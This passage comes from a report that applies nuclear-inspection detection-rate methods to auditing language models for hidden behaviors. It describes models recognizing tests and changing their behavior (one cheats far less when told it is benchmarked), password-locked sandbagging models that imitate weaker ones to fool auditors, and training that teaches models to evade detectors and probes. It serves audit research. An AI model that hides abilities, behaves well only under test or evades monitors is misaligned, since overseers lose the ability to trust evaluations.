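Auditors can easily run a language-model investigator four times, but the runs probably share many blind spots. People and tools that work in different ways would be better, although AuditBench's tools often failed on the same models. Researchers could test the estimate by planting 20 behaviors in one model and comparing the estimated total with the real one. Until then, auditors who have removed false alarms could take a high estimate as a reason to keep looking, but they should not stop because the estimate is low.

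## What changes if a flaw can adapt to the inspection?

A crack does not respond to inspection, so a POD measured last year can hold this year if the procedure stays the same.

A detection rate for hidden behaviors could go out of date in three ways. A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. A developer may use a detector's results during training, which favors versions of the model that the detector misses. Or someone may plant a behavior with a particular detector in mind.

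### Can models tell that someone is testing them?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models distinguish tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that called it a test. When one test and one real transcript were picked at random, the test had the higher score 76 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors.

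These figures measure an ability that models show when asked, but a model may never consider the question while it works. Writing style also influenced the answers, since every model judged real transcripts written by Claude models to be more genuine.

Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internals to look for unprompted recognition of a test. A language model then judges whether that awareness shaped something the audited model did. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported this for 43% of audit transcripts of its model Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent models. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe (described in Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*).

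### Recognition can make a model look better or worse

Suppose a model misbehaves in one reply per 1,000 in real use. An auditor who sends 2,300 test prompts would normally have a 90% chance of seeing the behavior. If the model recognizes 80% of the prompts as tests and behaves well on those, the rate in the test falls to one in 5,000 and the auditor's chance falls to 37%. The auditor would need about 11,500 prompts to get back to 90%. If the model recognizes every prompt as a test, the auditor won't see the behavior however many prompts they send.

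A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) shows an effect of this kind. On a task that tempted models to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. The 34% may underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in real use, because the model could have suspected a test without being told.

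OpenAI has evidence of the opposite effect. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real programming work. The models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57 to 84% of test cases and 5 to 24% of real ones. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

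The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of the gap. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought they had to resist malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. The test cases only approximately matched real ones.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested hardly affected their behavior in either direction, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. The two Fable models fit the second finding. An auditor therefore can't correct a test result by a standard factor, because the size and even the direction of the error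 depend on the model and the test. cheema complains that Anthropic reported how often awareness mattered in Mythos 5.2 but hardly estimated how it changed behavior.

### An audit of models built to underperform

A model is sandbagging when it hides an ability during a test. Sandbagging matters when developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

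The red team trained two of the models to underperform unless the prompt contained a "password", a particular string or format. The organizers could use the password to prove that these models had the ability they were hiding. Each sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. The other three models were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd habits that might look suspicious.

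The blue team had each model's weights and test transcripts, and a smaller model that it knew to be benign. It did not have the training data and was not allowed to work out which original model each one came from. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply linear probes for deception. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could also train the models on up to 16 examples of good answers. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each benign one.

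| Model | What the red team had made | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd habits of phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

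The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. The rules rewarded extreme estimates, so the team's percentages probably exaggerate its confidence.

The blue team missed Cedar because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. The probes gave Cedar consistently high deception scores, but the blue team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them. It had some reason for caution, since the probes also reacted to harmless habits and failed on Oak. Later analysis found that Oak's scores were no higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password.

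Training worked better. Cedar's scores rose sharply after the blue team trained it on a single correct example of a task. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later experiment raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. However, training is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because benign models can improve too. Baobab, a benign model, gained 10 points on a set of science questions, so the blue team remained suspicious of it.

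An earlier practice game shows how much detection depends on the red team's effort to avoid it. The red team made only a token effort in that game, and in 40 person-hours the auditors caught one of the two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms on the three benign ones. In the final game the auditors did far worse despite having much more time, though most of them were new. A detection rate from the practice game would not have held against models made with the auditors' methods in mind.

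Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one blue team per game are too few to estimate detection rates. The sandbagging models also followed a rule fixed in training, so they did not have to work out for themselves when to underperform. A model that reasons in writing about when to underperform might be easier to catch, while one that adapts to the auditor's attempts to detect it might be harder.

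### Looking for an improbable set of answers

Statisticians who study human exams have a method for spotting test-takers who cheat or answer carelessly. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to language models. They estimated the chance that a model gives the safe answer to a question as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ again converts a number to a probability. θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates safer models from less safe ones. The researchers estimated these values from the answers of up to 192 models.

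Suppose a model with a certain θ has a 95% chance of passing an easy question and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. The chance that it passes only the easy one is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%, while the chance that it passes only the hard one is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the second is about 170 times less likely. Over many questions, a model that changes its behavior on some of them tends to produce an improbable pattern.

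To test the method, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which made them look safer than usual rather than less capable. They set the threshold so that 10% of ordinary models would produce a false call. With the plainest wording of the instruction, the method flagged 10 of 11 runs in which a model was extra cautious only in its weakest category of harm, but only 2 of 11 in which it was extra cautious in every category. Across three wordings, the rates were 90% and 35%.

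Uniform caution is hard to detect because it produces the same pattern as a model that really is more cautious. Comparing a run with an earlier estimate of the same model's θ, based on 40 questions, flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks flagged 94 to 97% of altered runs of every kind, though adding a second check raises the chance of a false call. The comparison works only if the model was behaving normally when the earlier estimate was made. If a model has been extra cautious in every test since its release, the old and new estimates will agree. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that they altered the models only by prompting, and that a model trained to evade the checks might escape them.

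### A detector used in training wears out

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model, 100 of which have a hidden behavior, and discards every version that a detector flags. If the detector has a POD of 90% and makes no false calls, the developer discards 90 of the 100 and keeps 910 versions, ten of which have the behavior. The share of versions with the behavior falls from 10% to 1.1%, which improves safety. But if the developer runs the same detector again, it will find none of the ten, so its POD for the remaining versions is zero.

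Using the detector's score as a training signal has a stronger effect, because every training step shifts the weights toward a lower score. The score may fall because the behavior is weakening or because its trace is changing into one the detector misses, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. In AuditBench, direct questions lost most of their value in this way once the team had trained its models not to confess.

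Taylor and colleagues cite earlier evidence that deliberate training can also teach a model to evade tools that read its activations. They barred their red team from training against those tools, to represent auditors who had held them back. The probes' partial success on Cedar is therefore evidence only for tools that the model's maker has not trained against.

### Two ways to stay ahead

Reading internals has one clear advantage over watching replies. A model that recognizes a test can change its answer, but its weights stay fixed during a scan. A tool that reads only the weights, such as Khilar's search for trigger words, gives the same result whether or not the model would recognize a test.

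Activations offer less protection because they depend on the input, and a test prompt may produce different activations than a real conversation would. Auditors can read activations from recorded real use, or look for signs inside the model that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in some of their layers, all six models with public weights it studied represented tests differently from real use. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its activations, they got it to behave in a test as it did with real users.

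This argument supports a detection rate only if the behavior leaves a readable trace in whatever the auditors inspect, even when the model isn't showing that behavior. Auditors would also have to measure the rate on models that change their behavior in tests. The probes worked on Cedar but failed on Oak, so auditors can't assume that a rate measured on one such model applies to another.

Auditors can also hold back a tool from use in training. Its overall POD alone doesn't show whether it will help. Suppose the tool in use finds 90 of 100 behaviors and the held-back tool finds 60. If their misses are independent, the held-back tool would find about six of the ten behaviors that the first tool missed. But it might instead find 58 of the 90 that the first tool caught and only two of the ten it missed, which would make its POD on those ten 20%. Researchers would have to measure the held-back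 tool's POD on models that have already passed the first tool, including models trained against that tool.

A held-back tool also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who retrains a model after each alarm until it passes is selecting for flaws the tool misses. Suppose five retrained versions all still have the behavior, and the tool has an independent 60% chance of finding it in each. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by limiting the number of attempts and not telling the developer what the tool detected. But keeping the tool secret makes it harder for other researchers to check its detection rate.

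### A detection rate with an expiry date

Anyone reporting a POD for hidden behaviors would need to include the model's training history, including whether the developer used the same detector, or one that responds to similar traces, to train the model, choose between versions or decide when to stop training.

It would also have to cover what information the model has about the inspection. Papers that describe an audit can end up in later models' training data. Auditors could report whether this happened, how well the model distinguishes their prompts from real use, and how its behavior changes when it classifies a prompt as a test.

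Finally, the rate would need an expiry date. It does not change over time for one set of weights and one fixed tool, but it becomes doubtful when auditors apply it to a model trained later or to one whose maker could have studied the tool. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The rate should therefore expire with the next round of training and, for models from untrusted makers, on the day the tool becomes public.

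Auditors could renew the POD estimate by planting ten new behaviors in the newest model and repeating the trial. If the POD were still 90%, they would find seven or fewer only 7% of the time. If it had fallen to 50%, they would find seven or fewer 95% of the time, so the trial would usually reveal the drop. A fall to 70% would be much easier to miss, because they would still find eight or more 38% of the time.

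## How can an inspection be approved when test specimens are scarce?

Nuclear plants seldom have enough cracked specimens for a full POD trial. To show a POD of 95% with 95% confidence, inspectors would have to find 59 out of 59 flaws, and repeat the trial for every other type of flaw. Cracks that resemble those in a reactor are very expensive to make or buy, and Annis and Gandossi note that sometimes nobody can supply them.

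The variety of possible flaws makes the shortage of specimens worse. Shepherd, Gandossi and Simola (2009), in *Link Between Risk-Informed In-Service Inspection and Inspection Qualification*, list seven properties of a flaw that affect ultrasonic detection: depth, length, location, tilt, skew, shape and roughness. Testing three values of each would give 2,187 combinations, and testing 59 flaws per combination would require about 129,000 flaws for one kind of weld.

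When test specimens are scarce, European nuclear operators replace part of the trial with a technical justification, a written case that an inspection will find the flaws it must find. The case draws on physics, modeling and earlier trials.

### The European procedure, step by step

The operators' network, ENIQ, published its method in 1995. The current edition is the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026). "Qualification" here means showing that an inspection is fit for a particular job.

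The plant operator begins by describing the component, the flaws that the inspection must find (including their type, size, position and orientation), and the detection rate it must reach. The flaws may be ones that inspectors have found in similar components or ones that engineers think could occur. If nobody can specify the types and positions of the flaws, ENIQ considers qualification impossible.

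Next, the engineers list everything about the equipment, component and flaw that might affect the result. They pick out the essential parameters, meaning those with a significant effect, and set a range for each. For a pipe weld, these might include the probe's frequency, the wall thickness and the tilt of the crack. The approval holds only within those ranges. Making such a list might have exposed the gap in NASA's radiography tests, which had left out beam angle and wall thickness.

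The engineers then argue that the inspection will find even the most difficult flaw within the ranges. Suppose an untilted crack in the weld gives an echo 20 decibels (dB) above the noise, the echo weakens by 2 dB for each degree of tilt, and inspectors report any echo at least 6 dB above the noise. If cracks tilt by at most 5 degrees, the weakest echo is 10 dB above the noise, so the inspection should find them all. If they can tilt by 10 degrees, the weakest echo is no stronger than the noise, and the engineers need a second probe at another angle.

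This reasoning reduces the number of test specimens needed. If the echo weakens steadily with tilt, a test at 5 degrees also covers every smaller angle. The engineers can support the argument with calculations, laboratory measurements and experience from other plants. ENIQ warns that a mathematical model must first be validated for the conditions of the inspection. Engineers often have to check field experience too, which may involve cutting parts open.

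Practical trials follow where the argument is not enough. ENIQ prefers open trials for testing the procedure and equipment. In an open trial, the inspectors may know where the flaws are, but they have to explain their results in full. Blind trials can then test the inspectors. Separating the two helps show whether a missed flaw was due to the method or the inspector. The specimens normally include the flaws that the engineers judge most difficult.

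A qualification body assesses all this evidence and issues the certificates. It can be an outside organization, an independent part of the operator's company, or a panel that the parties assemble for one inspection. A certificate for a procedure can last indefinitely, but the body has to assess any technical change to the procedure. Inspectors' certificates normally expire. If the inspection can detect flaws but not measure them well enough, the body has to state this on the certificate. Where the law requires qualification, the regulator still makes the final decision.

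### The American test

In the United States, nuclear plants follow Section XI of the boiler and pressure vessel code published by ASME, a society of mechanical engineers. For ultrasonic inspection, Appendix VIII of that section relies on performance demonstration, in which procedures, equipment and inspectors have to pass tests on flawed specimens. Inspectors aren't told where the flaws are, and the rules limit both misses and false calls. American utilities share the cost of the specimens through a common program.

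A blind test can reveal a mistake in the engineers' reasoning, because the inspector either finds the flaw or doesn't. But a small test proves little about the inspector's probability of detection (POD). Suppose an inspector has to find at least eight flaws out of ten. An inspector with a POD of 90% passes 93% of the time, but one with a POD of 60% still passes 17% of the time, or 31% if allowed a second attempt. With 95% confidence, a single pass rules out only a POD below about 49%. The 29-of-29 test is far stricter, but many good inspectors fail it.

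The two systems overlap, since ENIQ also uses blind trials and American engineers also use physics to design procedures. They differ mainly in how they justify generalizing from a few test flaws to all the flaws that could occur. Under ENIQ, engineers have to write that argument down and defend it, while in a performance demonstration much of it is implicit in the choice of specimens.

### Calculating a detection rate

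Engineers can also use a physical model to calculate POD. They call this modeled or model-assisted POD. BINDT's *2022 Technique Validation and Standards Workshop Report* attributes the growing interest in this approach to the time and cost of experimental trials. Ballisat's doctoral thesis, *A General Approach To Model Assisted Qualification of Non-Destructive Inspections*, describes those costs as a significant barrier for Britain's Ministry of Defence.

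In a modeled POD, a computer draws many imaginary flaws at random, calculates the signal from each and counts how many signals exceed the threshold. In the pipe weld, cracks tilted by up to 7 degrees give an echo of at least 6 dB. If tilts from 0 to 10 degrees are equally common, the calculated POD is 70%. If the range is 0 to 8 degrees instead, it is 88%. The physics is the same in both cases, and only the assumption about which cracks occur has changed. The worst-case argument needs only the range of tilts, which is often easier to defend than how common each tilt is.

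Even a correct signal calculation does not establish whether a person will notice the signal. Shepherd and colleagues describe blind trials that measured this step separately, using artificial flaws that gave signals of different strengths. These are the results for manual ultrasonic inspection:

| Signal above noise | Flaws found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0–7.4 dB | 7 of 21 | 33% |
| 7.5–9.9 dB | 32 of 56 | 57% |
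| 10.0–12.4 dB | 37 of 56 | 66% |
| 12.5–14.9 dB | 24 of 28 | 86% |
| 15.0–17.4 dB | 7 of 7 | 100% |

The flaws only had to produce signals of the right strength, so they did not have to look like real cracks. The results might therefore apply to many inspections. They also undermine the argument for the pipe weld. The weld's weakest echo, at 10 dB, is well above the reporting threshold, but inspectors in these trials missed about a third of such signals.

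With so few trials, the 95% lower bound for 24 of 28 is only about 70%, assuming the trials were independent. Shepherd and colleagues also caution that detection can depend on more than signal strength, for example when an inspector has to recognize a pattern in an automated scan.

A plant may not need a full POD curve. Shepherd and colleagues calculated how much an inspection reduces the risk of failure, ignoring crack growth. In tough metal with mostly small cracks, which they considered the most realistic case, this reduction depended mainly on the POD for large cracks and hardly on the rest of the curve. A claim such as "at least 80% for cracks deeper than 8 mm" could then be enough, and experts would find it easier to judge than a whole curve.

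### Counting an argument as extra trials

ENIQ's method usually ends in a judgment of high confidence in the inspection, without a number. Gandossi and Simola (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework for the Quantitative Modelling of the ENIQ Methodology*, proposed quantifying this confidence by treating the technical justification as a number of imaginary trials and adding these to the real ones.

The calculation starts from a uniform prior, which means treating every POD between 0 and 100% as equally likely before seeing any evidence. After *h* hits and no misses, the probability that the POD is below *p* is p^(h+1). Setting this to 5% gives the lower bound:

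p = 0.05^(1/(h + 1))

With 12 hits in 12 trials, the lower bound is 0.05^(1/13), or 79%. If experts decide that the technical justification is worth ten more hits, *h* becomes 22 and the bound rises to 88%. The table shows the effect of other decisions on the same 12 trials.

| Hits credited to the justification | Lower bound on POD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79% |
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 16 | 90% |
| 30 | 93% |

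Given the prior and the credit, there is a 95% chance that the POD is above each of these bounds. The confidence levels in the 29-crack test have a different meaning. The prior also works like one extra hit, so 28 hits, rather than 29, are enough for a bound of 90%.

A justification may also contain evidence that the inspection misses some flaws. In one of Gandossi and Simola's examples, experts value a justification at 30 trials and score its evidence at 91.5%, which they enter as 27.45 hits and 2.55 misses. To reach a lower bound of 90%, the inspectors then have to detect all of 45 real flaws, whereas 28 out of 28 would have been enough without the justification.

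Gandossi and Simola call this an apparent paradox. It arises because a score of 91.5% is evidence for a POD of about 91.5%, which is barely above 90%. They also round the number of misses up to three, but even without rounding, the inspectors would need nearly 40 hits.

To avoid this problem, they suggest counting a justification only as hits, unless it reveals a definite limitation of the inspection. Weaker evidence then adds fewer hits rather than some misses. If the justification in the example counted as 27 hits and no misses, one successful trial would complete the proof. With the same justification, the proof could require 45 real flaws or one, depending on the scoring rule. Counting only hits is convenient, but it assumes that more evidence can never lower an estimate of the POD.

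Using the most difficult flaws as test specimens can also justify some credit, because finding them is stronger evidence that the inspection will detect the remaining flaws than finding average ones. Gandossi and Simola calculated that finding 10 out of 10 of the hardest flaws gives about as much confidence in detecting the others as finding 20 out of 20 average flaws. This assumes that the engineers have correctly identified the hardest flaws.

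### Who decides what the argument is worth?

Experts decide how much credit to give the justification for a new procedure, and no formula can check their decision. Gandossi and Simola leave the responsibility with whoever uses their method. Their table of possible weights, which is only an illustration, has the justification supplying 10 to 80% of the total evidence. To reach a lower bound of 90% on the probability of detection, the inspection would have to find 26 real flaws at a weight of 10%, but only six at a weight of 80%. Six hits alone give a lower bound of only 65%, so at that weight most of the claimed reliability would come from the experts' opinion.

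Shepherd and colleagues also describe a simpler way to collect these opinions. Each member of the qualification body says whether they are 80% confident that the POD exceeds 50%, then 60%, and so on until they can't decide. They repeat this for 95% confidence and then compare answers. If they still disagree, the person calculating the plant's risk can use the average or the lowest value. This method shows where the experts disagree, but it can't detect a mistaken belief they all share.

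The argument and the trials can also share a mistake, which Gandossi and Simola warn would then count twice. For example, the engineers might wrongly believe that tilt makes cracks hard to find, when the real difficulty is that some cracks are pressed shut. Their argument would then overstate how many cracks the inspection finds, and they would also fill the test specimens with tilted, open cracks.

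They also criticize how the nuclear industry talks about POD. Practitioners often say they have "high confidence" in an inspection when they mean that its POD is high. These are separate claims, since three hits out of three suggest a high POD but give little confidence in it. Some qualifications also compare the share of hits in a very small trial with a target rate, without stating the uncertainty.

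Gandossi and Simola also question the habit of treating POD as a function of crack size alone. A crack's tilt or roughness may matter more than its size, and an ultrasonic technique that detects sound scattered from a crack's tips may be less likely to find a large buried crack if one tip is close to the surface. An argument that covers only the smallest crack would not account for these cases.

### Safety cases and audits of AI developers

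AI developers and auditors have begun to use a similar document called a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It covers more than a technical justification. A developer might argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or that other safeguards would contain the harm if the model misbehaved. If the argument relies on an audit that found no hidden behavior, it also needs evidence of how often that audit would detect such behavior if it were present.

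Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside auditors examine such documents along with the developer's models, computing hardware and management. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Duration | Access | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several versions of a model, and some internal information | Feasible |
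| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Partial access to the internals of key systems, safety cases and staff interviews | Expected by early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Enough to understand all systems, hardware and management | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for leading developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At AAL-2, auditors would use some access to internals to look for sandbagging, but they would get full white-box access only at AAL-3.

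The levels describe how long auditors work, what they can see and what they do with it, but they do not set a POD for the tools. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but an honest company can still give them a tool that misses most hidden behaviors. ENIQ asks for the required detection rate to be stated at the start, and an audit standard could do the same for each behavior the auditors claim to cover.

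California's SB 53, one of the laws that Brundage and colleagues cite, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to disclose the role of outside evaluators. It sets no minimum detection rate for the tools they use.

Brundage and colleagues do share ENIQ's concern with the limits of an approval. They want auditors to list the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. They also point out that a developer has many models, including internal versions and versions for particular customers, so a sound finding about the best-known model may be misleading about the rest. Changing a system prompt or giving a model a new tool can alter its behavior even when the weights stay the same, so the system prompt and the available tools would be essential parameters in ENIQ's terms.

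### A technical justification for a white-box tool

Khilar's search for trigger words is a good candidate for a technical justification, because it has a declared type of flaw and a fixed calculation. It looks for words to which fine-tuning has unusually changed a network's response. This is how far auditors could get with each part of the document:

| Part of the justification | What auditors could write today | What is missing |
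|---|---|---|
| The component | The exact weights and the original model | Nothing essential |
| The flaws to find | Fixed trigger phrases containing ordinary words, learned in fine-tuning | A description that covers other hidden behaviors |
| The procedure | The formula, the clean models for comparison and the alarm threshold | Nothing essential |
| Essential parameters | Model size, training method and the matrices inspected | Safe ranges, and a reason to think the list is complete |
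| Earlier trials | Detection in 14 models with six different phrases | Large models and natural behaviors |
| The worst case | The weakest trace measured so far | A theory of which trigger leaves the weakest trace |
| Extension to new cases | Comparisons with similar models | A validated model that predicts the trace |

The description of the component, here an AI model, could be more exact than any a nuclear engineer can write of a weld. What is missing is mostly physical reasoning. An open crack has to reflect sound because it is a gap in the metal. The backdoor Khilar tested still worked without the trace the tool detects, and no one has yet explained why another backdoor would have to leave one.

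Auditors have sound theory for a few smaller questions, such as how averaging dilutes a trace or how many prompts they need to see a behavior that occurs at a given rate. But they have no law linking a behavior to its trace, so they cannot identify in advance which behavior is hardest to detect and argue that all others are easier.

Tools whose output needs an interpreter are also harder to qualify. ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it doesn't fully describe the decision steps, because the result could then depend too much on one expert's experience. A language model that reads a tool's output and guesses the hidden behavior has no such written steps. Testing a frozen copy many times makes its results repeatable but doesn't explain them. A learned component doesn't in itself rule out qualification, since ENIQ's machine learning guidance, *Qualification of NDT Systems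 that Make Use of ML* (2021), treats qualifying such systems as mostly similar to qualifying traditional ones.

Earlier trials of white-box tools could count against a new one. Suppose a new tool finds all 12 planted behaviors in a test, and experts treat its technical justification as equivalent to ten more trials. If they assume a 44% success rate for those ten trials, matching the best earlier white-box tool in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison, the justification adds 4.4 hits and 5.6 misses. The lower bound on the POD then falls from 79% to about 57%. Experts could argue that the new tool works differently and deserves a higher rate, but they would need a reason beyond its 12 hits, which the calculation already includes.

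Nuclear engineers use theory to make up for a shortage of specimens. Auditors have little theory to draw on, but they can make hundreds of test models. These models lack variety and realism, because many of them share the same few behaviors. In the example, finding 16 more distinct behaviors without a miss would raise the lower bound from 79% to 90% without relying on a theoretical argument.

A technical justification would still help auditors plan that trial. ENIQ lists designing efficient trials among the purposes of a technical justification, and this only requires reasoning that suggests where a tool might fail. Auditors could use what they know about planting methods, triggers and layers to choose the 16 behaviors they think the tool is most likely to miss. If the reasoning is wrong, the trial will be easier than they intended, but every hit they count will still be one they observed.
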